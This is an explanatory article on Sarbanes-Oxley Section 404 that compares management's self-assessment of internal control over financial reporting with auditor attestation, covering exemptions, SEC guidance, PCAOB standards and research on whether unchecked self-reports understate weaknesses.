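# Management self-assessment and independent auditor attestation of internal control

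## What Section 404 requires and of whom

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a US securities law, requires public companies to report on their internal control over financial reporting (usually shortened to "controls"), which is the set of procedures a company uses to make its published accounts reliable. Every year management must publish a management report on whether the company's controls are effective. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also examine the controls and publish an opinion on them, which is called auditor attestation. Most smaller and newly listed companies are exempt from attestation, so their investors have only management's assessment of the controls.

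Because of the exemption, two large groups of companies file the same kind of self-assessment, but auditors check only one group's. This makes Section 404 useful for studying whether organisations that nobody checks report fewer problems than they have. The question also matters outside accounting. For example, companies that develop advanced AI publish safety frameworks, which set rules for testing their most capable models and for the safeguards those models require, and often judge for themselves whether they have followed their own frameworks.

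### The law

Congress first required companies to have internal controls in the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, according to the *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019), a primer from the Center for Audit Quality, a policy group affiliated with the accounting profession. That law did not make companies tell the public whether their controls worked. Congress added that duty in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Starting in 2001, accounting failures at Enron, WorldCom and other companies had led to corrected accounts and bankruptcies that hurt thousands of shareholders and employees. *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, traces the 2002 Act to those failures. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit body that sets standards for public company auditors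 and inspects their work. The PCAOB answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of public companies.

Section 404(a), which appears in the U.S. Code under *Management assessment of internal controls*, directs the SEC to write rules requiring every annual report to contain an internal control report. The internal control report must "state the responsibility of management for establishing and maintaining" adequate controls and contain "an assessment, as of the end of the most recent fiscal year", of whether they are effective.

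Subsection (b) requires the accounting firm that audits the company's accounts to "attest to, and report on" management's assessment, following the PCAOB's standards. The firm does this as part of the ordinary audit, because the attestation may not be "the subject of a separate engagement". The literal text requires the auditor to judge management's assessment, but since 2007 auditors have given their opinion on the controls themselves.

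Congress later narrowed subsection (b) twice, mainly to spare smaller and newer companies the cost. In 2010 it added subsection (c), which exempts any company that is neither an "accelerated filer" nor a "large accelerated filer", two size classes that the SEC defines. In 2012 it exempted emerging growth companies, which are recently listed companies below a revenue limit. Neither change affected subsection (a), so exempt companies must still give their investors a management report.

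### A control, and three grades of failure

The SEC defines internal control as a process that a company's top executive and top financial officer design or supervise, and that its board, managers and staff carry out, to give "reasonable assurance" that the accounts are reliable. Reasonable assurance is less than certainty. The Center for Audit Quality points out that people make mistakes, that cost limits the controls a company will put in place, and that colluding employees or a determined senior manager can defeat a well-designed control.

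When a company pays a supplier, for example, a clerk enters the invoice and a second employee compares it with the delivery receipt before releasing the money. One person working alone could invent a supplier and pay it, while two would have to collude. Two people are also less likely to make the same honest mistake. Other controls cover the whole company. For example, the chief financial officer may compare actual spending with the budget each month, which can catch some of what the check on single payments misses.

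Suppose the second employee at one warehouse starts approving invoices in batches without looking at the receipts. This is a control deficiency, which exists when the design or operation of a control does not allow staff, in the ordinary course of their jobs, to prevent misstatements or detect them in time. If the warehouse buys almost only inexpensive supplies such as packing tape, the lapse is probably no more serious than that.

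If the habit spreads to every warehouse, much more money is at stake. The monthly budget review would still probably expose a large false payment, so management might classify the problem as a significant deficiency, the next grade. The SEC's *§ 240.12b–2 Definitions* (2024) defines this as less severe than a material weakness but important enough to merit the attention of those who oversee the company's financial reporting. In practice, that is the audit committee, the directors responsible for the accounts and the auditor.

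Then the budget review becomes a formality as well. A series of false invoices could now reach the published accounts unnoticed, so the company has a material weakness. The rule defines a material weakness as a deficiency, or a combination of deficiencies, that leaves a reasonable possibility that the company will not prevent or detect a material misstatement in time. A misstatement is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important in deciding whether to buy or sell the shares.

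Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard for audits of controls, a material weakness can exist even when the accounts contain no material misstatement. Grading a lapse in controls partly involves forecasting what could go wrong and how badly, so two honest people may grade the same lapse differently.

If a company has even one material weakness, its controls are ineffective and management must say so in its report. A company with nothing worse than significant deficiencies can report that its controls are effective and need not describe the deficiencies to the public. Whether a deficiency is classified as significant or as a material weakness therefore largely determines what investors learn. Management makes this decision first, and at an exempt company no auditor has to give an opinion on whether it is correct.

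### One day a year, and every quarter

The management report describes the company's controls on the last day of its fiscal year. Suppose a company whose year ends in December discovers the warehouse problem in March and retrains its staff by June, and the check then works properly through the autumn. Management can report effective controls as of December 31 and need not mention the weakness. If a weakness opens in November and remains open at year-end, the company must report ineffective controls, even if they worked for the first ten months. Counting the weaknesses in these reports therefore misses those that were fixed before year-end. Some of those can be traced through quarterly disclosures, where companies must report any change that has materially affected their controls.

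The chief executive and the chief financial officer must also each sign a separate certification with every quarterly and annual report. This requirement comes from Section 302, headed "Corporate responsibility for financial reports" in *Public Law 107-204* (2002), the Act as Congress passed it. The officers certify that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no materially false statement, and that the accounts fairly present the company's finances. They accept responsibility for the controls. They also certify that they have told the auditor and the audit committee about significant deficiencies and material weaknesses, and about any fraud by people with a significant role in the controls.

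Section 302 covers both exempt and non-exempt companies, and no auditor attests to what the officers sign. Each quarter, the officers evaluate "disclosure controls", a wider set of procedures for getting all reportable information to the right people in time. This evaluation does not replace management's yearly Section 404 assessment or require management to repeat it in full each quarter.

### Restatements

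A restatement is a company's correction of an error discovered in its published accounts. The GAO explains that companies can announce one on Form 8-K, the SEC's form for material news that arises before the next regular report. For a smaller error, a company may only revise the old figures where they reappear in its next accounts, so a study's count of restatements depends partly on whether the researchers include these revisions.

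Researchers use restatements as a sign that controls had failed, since a material error got past them. If management had reported that controls were effective that year, the restatement casts doubt on its report. The sign is imperfect because a weakness may not lead to an error, or the error may never be discovered. Effective controls can also miss an occasional misstatement, since they provide only reasonable assurance.

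### Two kinds of audit

Exempt companies still need an independent auditor to audit their yearly accounts and give an opinion on whether the figures are free of material misstatement. The auditor can often decide this from direct evidence, for example by writing to suppliers to confirm what the company owes them or by tracing a sample of recorded payments back to delivery receipts. In the warehouse example, every payment in the sample might be genuine, and the accounts would then deserve a clean opinion.

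In an audit of controls at the same warehouse, the auditor instead assesses whether the company's own staff would have stopped a false invoice. This requires testing the control itself, perhaps by watching an employee carry it out or by looking for evidence that somebody compared the receipts before approving the payments. The auditor could conclude that staff would not have stopped a false invoice, even in a year when every figure in the accounts was right.

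When a company needs attestation, the same firm audits both its financial statements and its internal control in what the PCAOB calls an integrated audit. The two audits have different objectives, but one set of control tests can serve both, and good results ordinarily let the auditor do less direct checking of the figures. In an audit of the financial statements alone, the auditor must understand the controls well enough to plan the work, but generally has to test them only when intending to rely on them. A company exempt from attestation can therefore have a material weakness in an area where the auditor had no reason to test controls.

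### Who needs attestation

A company's filer status largely decides whether it is exempt. The SEC sorts companies into large accelerated, accelerated and non-accelerated filers, named for their annual report deadlines, which are 60, 75 and 90 days after year-end respectively. The main test is size, measured by "public float", the market value of the shares not held by insiders or controlling owners. The table gives the rules in force in December 2026, which a May 2026 proposal would change to exempt most companies. The proportion of companies in each group comes from that proposal, the SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), and is based on the status that companies reported on the covers of their 2024 annual filings.

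| Status | Public float | Annual revenue | Management report | Auditor attestation | Share of companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large accelerated filer | $700 million or more | Any | Yes | Yes | 35.4% |
| Accelerated filer | $75 million to under $700 million | $100 million or more | Yes | Yes, unless also an emerging growth company | 12.7% |
| Non-accelerated filer | Under $75 million | Any | Yes | No | 51.9%, together with the row below |
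| Non-accelerated filer | $75 million to under $700 million | Under $100 million | Yes | No | See the row above |
| Emerging growth company (overlaps with the accelerated and non-accelerated rows) | Under $700 million in most cases | Under $1.235 billion | Yes | No | 22.5% |

The thresholds in the table are for entering a status, and those for leaving are lower. An accelerated filer stays one until its float drops below $60 million or its revenue falls far enough to qualify it for the low-revenue exemption. A large accelerated filer keeps that status until its float drops below $560 million. A company with a float of $65 million may therefore need attestation while another with the same float does not, only because their status in earlier years differed. Companies measure their float on the last business day of their second fiscal quarter, so if a company's fiscal year is the calendar year,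 its share price at the end of June can determine whether it needs an auditor's opinion on its controls that December.

Newly public companies get extra time. A company cannot become an accelerated filer until it has reported to the SEC for twelve months and filed one annual report, and a newly public company may omit even the management report from its first annual report. Emerging growth status lasts until the end of the fiscal year after the fifth anniversary of the company's first registered share sale. It ends sooner if revenue reaches $1.235 billion, if the company issues more than $1 billion of non-convertible debt within three years, or if it becomes a large accelerated filer.

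Most "smaller reporting companies", which may publish less detail in their filings, need no auditor's attestation, but only because they qualify for one of the exemptions above. A table by the law firm HSF Kramer lists such companies as exempt without noting the exception. The SEC counts 3.5% of companies as both smaller reporting companies and accelerated filers without emerging growth status, and those do need attestation. Section 404 does not apply to registered investment funds, and the SEC's rules exclude issuers of asset-backed securities.

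The SEC's categories add up to about 46% of companies that need attestation and 54% that are exempt. Nearly 6,000 companies filed annual reports on the domestic form in 2024, so roughly 3,200 were exempt. These companies are mostly very small and together account for about 0.75% of the total public float.

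## How management assesses its own controls

Neither Section 404(a) nor the SEC's first rules under it, issued in 2003, explain how management should assess the company's controls. In June 2007 the SEC issued interpretive guidance for management (Release 33-8810). The SEC's companion rule, *Amendments to Rules Regarding Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2007), makes following that guidance one way to satisfy Section 404(a).

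Larger companies had been publishing management reports since late 2004, and the cost had become a problem. Commenters told the SEC that managers had followed the PCAOB's standard for auditors because they had no instructions of their own, which probably led them to document and test more than necessary. Survey estimates of the early cost ranged from $860,000 to $5.4 million per company for companies with a public float above $75 million. One commenter thought management's own work could account for 70% to 75% of the total.

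Companies do not have to follow the guidance. Those that already had a working method could keep it, and a company that does follow the guidance does not have to say so to get the rule's protection. Legal protections of this kind, called safe harbors, usually depend on very specific conditions, but the SEC acknowledged that this guidance consists of broad principles. Under the guidance, management should look for controls that address the risk of a material misstatement and gather more evidence where the risk is higher. The accounting firm Deloitte's *3.6 Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* still refers companies to the guidance, particularly for grading deficiencies.

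### From a risk to a published conclusion

SEC staff also wrote a brochure that takes small companies through the guidance. In a hypothetical example of how the guidance works, a company makes industrial ovens and sells about 100 a year to bakeries at $300,000 each, for yearly revenue of $30 million. It records a sale once it has installed the oven and the bakery has signed an acceptance form. Its fiscal year ends on December 31, and it is exempt from attestation.

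Management begins by asking what could go wrong in the accounts, whether by mistake or by fraud. The oven maker, for example, might record a sale in December because the oven left the factory on December 28, even though the bakery didn't sign for it until January. As many as ten ovens are on their way to customers at year-end, so the error could reach $3 million, a tenth of the year's revenue. The executives also have a reason to make the error on purpose, because their bonuses depend on annual sales. An error in the company's prepaid insurance, by contrast, could not do much harm, because the insurance is a single $40,000 policy.

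Next, management looks for the controls that address the risk. It does not need to list every control in a process, and where two controls cover the same risk, it can choose the one that is easier to evaluate. The oven maker has two such controls. The controller, who runs the accounting department, compares each sale with the signed acceptance form before recording it. The chief financial officer compares monthly revenue with the installation schedule. The second control is less precise because it would probably reveal five missing installations but might not reveal one. The accounting software also rejects any sale without an order number, but management can leave this control out because it does not address the date of the sale.

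Management then decides how much evidence it needs that these controls work, based on how likely a material misstatement is and how likely the control is to fail. Under the SEC's guidance, critical accounting policies are ordinarily higher-risk areas. Controls carry more risk if they are complex, involve significant judgment or are open to management override, where a senior person orders staff to skip them. At the oven maker, both the revenue figure and the controller's check are high risk.

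Managers can get evidence by testing a control directly, by monitoring it through the year, or from what they see in their daily work. In a small company, they can limit further procedures by relying on their own knowledge and supervision. The people who run a control can also assess it themselves, which is self-assessment in a narrower sense than the yearly report. For example, the bookkeeper who checks the prepaid insurance every month might confirm on a short questionnaire that the checks took place. This is fairly weak evidence, because the bookkeeper has little reason to admit skipping one.

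The SEC accepts self-assessment in low-risk areas and expects more extensive testing in high-risk ones. The SEC staff's brochure advises that, as the risk rises, companies consider using "personnel who are more objective", checking the controls more thoroughly and testing them over longer periods. Objectivity is therefore a matter of degree. A colleague from another department is more objective than the person who runs the control, but both work for the managers who will sign the report.

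In January, the oven maker's management asks the payroll accountant, who has no part in recording sales, to compare 30 of the year's sales with their acceptance forms, including all 12 from December. Four of the December sales have no form. The controller explains that the chief financial officer wanted to close the books early, so the accounting department used shipping papers instead. One of the four bakeries had signed in December, and the other three signed in January. The company takes $900,000 out of December revenue before it publishes its accounts, so the published figures are correct.

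The control still failed, and management has to judge how serious the failure was. It considers how susceptible revenue is to loss or fraud, and how much money was exposed. The exposure is larger than the $900,000 that the payroll accountant found, because the same shortcut could have affected all ten ovens in transit. The chief financial officer's monthly review might ordinarily have caught an error of that size, but the chief financial officer had asked for the shortcut. So there was a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement would have reached the published accounts, which makes the failure a material weakness.

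The weakness still existed on December 31, so the annual report might state that controls were not effective at year-end because staff recorded some sales without evidence that customers had accepted the ovens. Management must describe the weakness, and the SEC advises it to consider also explaining how the weakness affects the accounts and what the company is doing about it. The company keeps, but does not publish, written records of how its controls work, how it gathered and evaluated the evidence, and why it reached its conclusion.

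### How much the guidance leaves to management

Management could have reported to investors that the controls were effective despite the same failure. If the oven maker had never had an error in its revenue, management might have rated the risk as low and asked only the controller whether the checks had taken place, and the controller might have said yes. Or management might have found the four sales but graded the failure as a significant deficiency because it considered the monthly review an adequate backup.

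Some of management's freedom in assessing its own controls is deliberate. Posner (2007) notes in *SEC's Guidance to Management on Evaluating Internal Control* that the SEC does not treat reasonableness as an "absolute standard of exactitude" and that reasonableness does "not imply a single conclusion". This makes it harder to show afterwards that a generous assessment was improper.

Most of the 210 commenters who wrote to the SEC about the draft guidance welcomed it, according to the SEC's summary of their letters, *Comments on the Proposed Interpretation; Proposed Rule on Management's Report*. Companies such as Neenah Paper and American Electric Power expected managers to take charge of their own assessments instead of relying on the auditor's judgment. Microsoft and the accounting firm Ernst & Young thought that an assessment under the guidance would cost less and find material weaknesses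 more reliably. Computer Sciences Corporation estimated that a company's compliance costs would fall by about 10% in the first year and by a further 15% to 20% after that. These were all predictions about a draft, and many of the commenters who made them stood to save money.

The argument for relying on management's own knowledge is strongest at small companies. If a company makes 100 large sales a year, its top managers may know about every one, and a formal test might tell them little. An SEC advisory committee on smaller companies pointed out in 2006 that such companies have too few staff to separate every conflicting duty and change too quickly to keep fixed, well-documented procedures. But the committee also noted that top managers at small companies have more direct contact with everything that goes on, which makes it easier for them to override a control. The manager whose daily knowledge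 counts as evidence may therefore also be the person best placed to override the control, as with the chief financial officer of the oven maker. The SEC responds by treating controls that managers can override as higher risk, but management also decides how high the risk is.

Other commenters worried about weak assessments. The Consumer Federation of America and two other consumer groups opposed both the guidance and the companion rule because they expected managers to claim the rule's protection for deficient work. Tatum feared a "minimalist" attitude. Grant Thornton and Ernst & Young, which was generally supportive, warned that managers might rely on monitoring that gives less persuasive evidence than they need. Several investor groups asked the SEC to emphasize that scaling down an assessment must not make it less rigorous.

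The SEC adopted the rule as proposed. It replied that it remained committed to requiring companies to perform a sufficient evaluation, and that sufficiency depends on each company's circumstances. The consumer groups' objection is much stronger for exempt companies than for audited ones, because the evidence at exempt companies ordinarily stays in their own files. Yet the SEC wrote the guidance particularly with smaller companies in mind.

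Management does not necessarily have to revise its report on controls after a restatement. Deloitte, KPMG and the Consumer Federation of America pointed out that the draft would require an auditor to re-evaluate its opinion on the controls after a restatement but would let management leave its earlier report unchanged. The two accounting firms wanted the SEC to make companies amend the latest report if a material weakness had existed at the time.

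### The first reports without an auditor

Companies with a public float below $75 million first had to publish a management report for fiscal years ending on or after December 15, 2007. The original date was in 2005, but the SEC postponed it several times, partly so that these companies could have the new guidance first. Auditor attestation was due a year after the management report, but the SEC kept postponing it until they were exempted in 2010, so the first small-company reports came from management alone. The SEC also let companies "furnish" these reports instead of "filing" them, which spared them one form of legal liability.

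In March 2008, *Déjà vu All Over Again* (Lynn, 2008) relayed the observations of Bob Dow, a lawyer who was following the new filings. About half of the annual reports he had seen on Form 10-KSB, a simplified form for small businesses, omitted management's assessment without explanation. Most small companies that used the ordinary annual form did seem to include it. This was one lawyer's impression of the earliest filings, so it may overstate how common the omissions were.

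The consultancy Lord & Benoit later looked at 3,321 small companies whose fiscal years ended between December 2007 and the end of January 2008. CFO magazine reported that 65% of them said their controls were effective. Nearly 20% published either no report or one without a conclusion. Lord & Benoit speculated that fewer companies would have claimed effective controls if auditors had reviewed the reports, but it did not test this.

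Of the 3,321 small companies, 575 (17%) reported ineffective controls, or about 21% of those that gave a conclusion. The magazine reported that more than a third had done so, twice the rate among larger companies in their own first year. That figure is too high and appears to include the companies that gave no conclusion.

For comparison, 598 of the 3,801 companies that filed management reports in the first year of Section 404 (15.7%) reported at least one material weakness, according to the Journal of Accountancy. These companies were larger, and auditors were also examining their controls. So the small companies reported ineffective controls somewhat more often, even with no auditor checking. They may also have had more weaknesses to report. Of the 575, 78% cited problems with staff competence or with the example set by top managers, 69% cited departures from accounting rules, and 33% relied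 too heavily on their outside auditors. Companies with these problems would be expected to report weaknesses more often, so the higher rate does not show whether they reported all the weaknesses they had.

SEC staff reviewed a selection of the first reports and described the defects at forums in 2008. The Center for Audit Quality passed their findings on to its members in *SEC's Findings of Section 404(a) Deficiencies for First Time Filers* (2008). Some companies had started an assessment and run out of time or money. Many did not mention whether they had done one, and some of these told the staff they had confused internal control over financial reporting with the wider "disclosure controls" that officers evaluate every quarter. Others wrongly believed they counted as newly public companies, or that the SEC had postponed management's report along with the auditor's. A few were shell companies,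 which have little or no business of their own, and thought the requirement did not apply to them. Some companies had apparently completed the assessment but left out the conclusion, sometimes after describing material weaknesses.

Much of this looks like confusion, but Lord & Benoit concluded that the repeated delays had emboldened some companies to do no work at all. *It is time for the SEC to take a stand on compliance*, an opinion piece in InvestmentNews, blamed self-assessment itself, reporting that most of the small companies its writer had spoken to felt no urgency about documenting their controls. Each explanation could be true of different companies, and a missing report doesn't show which one applies.

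If a company left out management's report on internal control, SEC staff treated its whole annual report as materially deficient. The company then could not use the short registration form for selling new shares (Form S-3) or register new shares for its employees (Form S-8). Its shareholders also could not use Rule 144, which lets holders of restricted shares resell them without registration. The company could remove most of these restrictions by amending its annual report to include management's conclusion, but it would still count as a late filer and could not file a new Form S-3.

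The staff applied these consequences whether the missing conclusion turned out to be "effective" or "ineffective". This gave companies a reason to publish a conclusion without penalizing them for admitting to a weakness. But it could not do much about companies that wrongly reported effective controls, because staff can spot a missing conclusion by reading the annual report but cannot tell from the report whether a claim of effective controls is justified. Mark Cheffers, the chief executive of the research firm Audit Analytics, told Treasury & Risk for *Small Companies on SOX* (2008) that no one knew which companies still had ineffective controls. He compared small companies seeking an exemption to small produce growers asking food regulators to excuse them from E. coli testing because it is a burden.

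## What the auditor gives an opinion on

An auditor who examines a company's controls could give an opinion on whether management has reported on them correctly or on whether the controls work. If the controls are sound and management has said so, both opinions are favorable, so the difference matters mainly when something has gone wrong.

Suppose the oven maker has grown too large for its exemption. Its accounting department recorded December sales from shipping papers, without signed acceptance forms. Management called this a material weakness and reported that controls were not effective on December 31. The auditor tests the same controls and agrees. An opinion on management's assessment would be clean, because management's conclusion was correct, but an opinion on the controls themselves would be "adverse", meaning that they were not effective.

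If management had instead graded the failure as a significant deficiency and reported effective controls, both opinions would be adverse. There are four possible combinations:

| Management reports | The auditor finds | Opinion on management's assessment | Opinion on the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective controls | No material weakness | Clean | Clean |
| Effective controls | A material weakness | Adverse | Adverse |
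| Ineffective controls | A material weakness | Clean | Adverse |
| Ineffective controls | No material weakness | Adverse | Clean |

The combination in the last row should be rare, since managers have little reason to announce a weakness that their auditor cannot find. Investors cannot tell whether the controls work from a clean opinion on management's assessment alone. They can work out whether management was right by comparing its report with the auditor's opinion on the controls.

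The SEC explained in 2007 that "assessment," in its rule on auditors' reports, meant the conclusion management published, not the quality of the work behind it. A clean opinion on the assessment therefore never meant that management had examined its controls well.

### From two opinions to one

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act supports both kinds of opinion. Section 404(b) requires the auditor to attest to management's assessment. Under Section 103, the PCAOB's standards must require the auditor to describe its testing of the controls, report what it found (including any material weaknesses), and evaluate whether the controls provide reasonable assurance.

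The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 2*, which governed the first attestations in late 2004, required both opinions in every report. Under that standard, the oven maker's auditor would have given a clean opinion on management's assessment and an adverse opinion on the controls.

In October 2003, the PCAOB originally proposed that the auditor would normally give an opinion on management's assessment, but would give a direct opinion on the controls if they were ineffective. It worried that investors would misread a report in which the auditor agreed with management that the controls did not work. Several commenters thought that changing the form of the opinion from case to case would also be confusing. Several auditors wanted to give only the direct opinion. Others wanted to give two opinions, one for each section of the Act, and the PCAOB took their advice.

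The larger dispute was over how much the auditor should test. Many companies argued that Congress had asked only for a check on management's assessment, so the auditor could review management's procedures and do little testing of its own. They said more testing would repeat the company's work at its expense. Some also objected to the word "audit" because the Act asks for an attestation, which they took to be a smaller job. Nearly all the investors and auditors who wrote to the PCAOB supported direct testing. The auditors stood to earn fees from this testing, but the investors would ultimately bear the cost and said it was reasonable.

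The PCAOB kept the direct testing. It reasoned that an auditor who looked only at what management had done could not be sure enough that management's conclusion was correct, and that investors who saw an auditor's report on a claim of effective controls would reasonably expect the auditor to have tested the controls. The PCAOB pointed to large federally insured banks, whose auditors had been attesting to controls since 1993. Those auditors could give an opinion on either management's assessment or the controls themselves, because the work was the same. If so, companies could not have saved much simply by choosing an opinion on the assessment.

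In December 2006 the SEC proposed to drop the opinion on management's assessment and keep the direct opinion. Comments were evenly split. Supporters, including Cisco, Procter & Gamble and Grant Thornton, thought a direct opinion gave investors more assurance and described the auditor's work more clearly. The other half, including Nike, Nasdaq and the Institute of Internal Auditors, also liked having one opinion but thought it should be the one on management's assessment. Some repeated the argument about duplicate testing. Others said the change directly conflicted with Section 404(b).

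The SEC adopted the change in June 2007, together with its guidance for management. It gave the same answer as the PCAOB on testing. It argued on the law that a direct opinion "necessarily conveys" whether management's assessment is fair, and that auditors would still have to modify their reports if it was not. It also wanted to make clear that auditors are not responsible for an opinion on management's process.

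The SEC's legal argument works in practice because management's conclusion and the auditor's opinion appear in the same annual report, so investors can compare them. The argument fits the words of Section 404(b) less well. The current standard, AS 2201, still begins with the old wording, "an audit of management's assessment", although it then defines the auditor's objective as expressing an opinion on the controls.

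The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 5* (2007) replaced No. 2 for fiscal years ending on or after November 15, 2007. It has since been amended and renumbered AS 2201. Further amendments take effect on December 15, 2026, but they only change one paragraph on planning and add another at the end.

Investors in an audited company therefore learn whether the auditor thinks the controls work, but not whether management would have reached the same conclusion without an audit.

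### Choosing what to test

Under AS 2201, the auditor must obtain reasonable assurance about whether any material weakness exists at the end of the fiscal year. The auditor uses the same general framework of criteria as management, but chooses which controls to test and does its own tests.

The auditor starts with the financial statements as a whole and with controls that cover the entire company. These include the example top managers set, the audit committee's oversight and the procedures for closing the books. The auditor then narrows the work to the accounts that could reasonably contain a material misstatement, and considers how one might arise. At the oven maker, the auditor would concentrate on revenue, especially whether the company had recorded January sales in December. The controls over the insurance policy would probably need no testing.

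Often the best way to learn how a process works is a walkthrough, in which the auditor follows one transaction from beginning to end. The auditor might trace the sale of one oven from the bakery's order through delivery and acceptance to the revenue figure, using the same documents and software as the company's staff. At each important step, the auditor asks employees what they are supposed to do and how they handle other kinds of sales. An accountant explaining an ordinary sale in May might mention that in December the forms tend to arrive late and the department uses shipping papers instead.

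The auditor next chooses which controls to test. Like management, the auditor does not need to test every control or to test two that do the same job. The oven maker's auditor would probably choose the controller's comparison of sales with acceptance forms, and might add the chief financial officer's monthly review.

The PCAOB lets auditors use some work by the company's own staff, depending on how competent and objective those people are. Auditors should not use any work by someone with little objectivity, however competent that person is. The payroll accountant who compared 30 sales with their forms had no part in recording the sales, so the auditor might rely on that work to some extent. But auditors must do more themselves as the risk rises, and revenue is the riskiest area at this company.

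### Testing design and operation

A control can fail because it is badly designed or because nobody carries it out properly, so the auditor tests both its design and its operation. To test the design, the auditor considers whether the control would prevent or detect a material error if a competent person with the necessary authority performed it as intended. The controller's check passes this test because the signed form shows when the bakery accepted the oven. If the form had no date, the controller could check every sale as intended and still record some in the wrong year.

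To test operation, the auditor finds out whether the controller does the check and is competent to do it. The PCAOB ranks four kinds of test by how much evidence they ordinarily provide, from least to most: asking the controller, watching the controller work, inspecting the forms, and repeating the check. Asking alone cannot support a conclusion that a control is effective. The SEC's guidance is less strict for management, which can accept a low-risk control as effective on the word of the person who runs it.

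As in management's assessment, riskier controls need more evidence and testing over longer periods. Tests close to year-end provide more evidence than earlier ones. If the auditor tests the controller's check in September, it must decide what further work it needs to do to cover the months to December. It should also vary its tests from year to year so the company cannot predict them.

Like management's report, the auditor's opinion covers only the last day of the fiscal year. If the company replaces a weak control in August, the auditor can test the new one without testing the old one, as long as the new one has operated long enough to judge.

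One missing form would not necessarily make the controller's check ineffective, because controls provide only reasonable assurance. The auditor would have to decide how much the exception matters. In general, though, the auditor needs less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than to conclude that it works.

### Grading the failures

The auditor grades a deficiency much as management does, by how likely the controls are to miss a misstatement and how large the misstatement could be. Another control can make up for a failed one only if it is precise enough to catch a material error.

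AS 2201 lists four indicators of a material weakness:

- The auditor or the company discovers fraud of any size by senior management.
- The company restates earlier accounts to correct a material misstatement.
- The auditor finds a material misstatement in the current year's accounts that the company's controls would have missed.
- The audit committee does a poor job of overseeing the company's financial reporting and controls.

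The auditor also considers whether the controls would satisfy prudent officials managing their own affairs. Like management's grading, this test leaves room for judgment.

In 2007, some commenters wanted to reserve "material weakness" for cases where an error was more probable. Two proposed replacing a "reasonable possibility" of a material misstatement with a "reasonable likelihood", and the American Bar Association's committees proposed a probability above 50%. The SEC refused because a higher threshold would let companies claim effective controls while running a greater risk of material error. It also saw no sign that companies were disclosing too many material weaknesses, since the number had fallen every year. Managers and auditors use the same threshold, so if they classify a deficiency differently, the reason should be the facts or their judgment.

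Auditors do not have to search for anything less serious than a material weakness. They must report any significant deficiency they come across to the audit committee in writing, but they may not publish a statement that they found none.

### Reporting

Before publishing its opinion, the auditor must tell management and the audit committee in writing about every material weakness it found. The auditor also collects signed statements from management confirming that management disclosed all the deficiencies it found, identified those it considers significant deficiencies or material weaknesses, and did not use the auditor's tests as part of the basis for its own assessment. If management refuses to sign, the auditor must either withdraw or decline to give an opinion.

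The auditor must give an adverse opinion if there is even one material weakness. If management's report describes the weakness fairly, the auditor identifies it and refers to management's description. If management's report leaves it out, the PCAOB requires the auditor to disclose the omission and describe the weakness and its possible effect on the accounts. Management therefore cannot keep a material weakness from investors once the auditor has found it and classified it as material.

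The auditor must also disclose whether its adverse opinion on the controls affected its opinion on the accounts. At the oven maker it probably would not have, because the company took the $900,000 out of December revenue in time. Investors would then see a clean opinion on the accounts and an adverse opinion on the controls.

### Whether management's grade sways the auditor

An auditor may learn how management graded a deficiency before grading it themselves. In *Reducing Management's Influence on Auditors' Judgments*, Earley, Hoffman and Joe (2008) used an experiment to study how this knowledge affects auditors' initial judgments. They expected auditors to be vulnerable to the "curse of knowledge", a bias in which people cannot ignore information they already have. For example, an auditor who knows that the oven maker's management called the missing forms a significant deficiency might find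 it harder to see them as a material weakness.

Management's grades influenced the auditors, and Earley and colleagues concluded that the influence was unintentional. The design of their experiment allowed them to distinguish this from deliberate use of the grades as evidence from people who know the company well. If they are right, telling auditors to make up their own minds may not help much, because auditors may believe that they already have.

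The experiment also tested a remedy, which was to have auditors evaluate and write down both how likely a control problem was to affect the accounts and how large the effect could be. Management's grades influenced these auditors less. AS 2201 requires auditors to consider the same two factors, which may provide some of this protection. That could depend on whether they work through both factors carefully or start from management's grade and look for reasons to accept it.

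The experiment took place under the old standard and measured initial assessments. In a real audit, more evidence may arrive and senior colleagues may review the grade before the firm publishes its opinion. The results show one way an auditor's judgment can become less independent of management's, but not how often this changes a published opinion.

### Two disagreements in four years

In its May 2026 proposal, the SEC compared management's and auditors' conclusions for fiscal years 2021 to 2024. The proportions reporting ineffective controls were nearly identical, and the SEC found only two cases in which management and the auditor disagreed. About 2,750 companies a year need attestation, so the comparison may have covered around 11,000 pairs of reports.

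By the time their conclusions appear in the annual report, management and the auditor have seen the same evidence. The SEC points out that management and the audit committee learn of any material weakness the auditor discovers, and that the auditor learns of what management finds. The figures above therefore don't necessarily show that managers assess their controls very accurately or that attestation adds almost nothing.

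Suppose the oven maker's management had only asked the controller whether the checks took place, and was preparing to report effective controls. In January the auditor finds the four December sales without forms and informs management in writing. Management can no longer rely on the controller's answer. It could still insist that the controls were effective, but the auditor would then publish the weakness and state that management had left it out. So management looks into the problem and reports ineffective controls. The SEC's data would show that management and the auditor agreed, although management's original conclusion was wrong.

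If 100 audited companies each disclosed a material weakness in their annual reports, management and auditor would agree in all 100 cases, whether managers had found every weakness themselves or had found 30 and learned of the other 70 from their auditors. The number of disagreements therefore does not show whether managers assess their controls well or accept their auditors' corrections.

The SEC's count could also have missed some disagreements because it used the last amended report for each year. If a company first reported effective controls and later amended its report to match the auditor's, the SEC would have counted the two as agreeing. In the two remaining cases, the published conclusions still differed after any amendments.

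Some of the agreement may reflect good work by managers. The SEC suggests that the prospect of an audit may lead management to strengthen controls even if the auditor never finds a weakness. Managers who expect an auditor to test the acceptance forms have a reason to check them first, so their assessments might be accurate without any correction from the auditor. Managers at an exempt company do not have the same reason to be careful.

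Management and the auditor can also agree and both be wrong. If neither notices the missing forms, or if the auditor accepts a grade that is too low, both will report that the controls are effective. *Exploring the Auditor's Role in Internal Control Misreporting*, by Aobdia, Choudhary and Sadka, cites earlier research which found that companies and their auditors often fail to report existing weaknesses. The SEC's comparison would count each of those failures as an agreement.

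## Internal audit between management and the outside auditor

Many larger companies also have internal auditors, who report to the board's audit committee instead of to the managers whose controls they test. They work at the company all year, so they may find a weakness months before the outside auditor would. If their work is good enough, a company might not need attestation as well.

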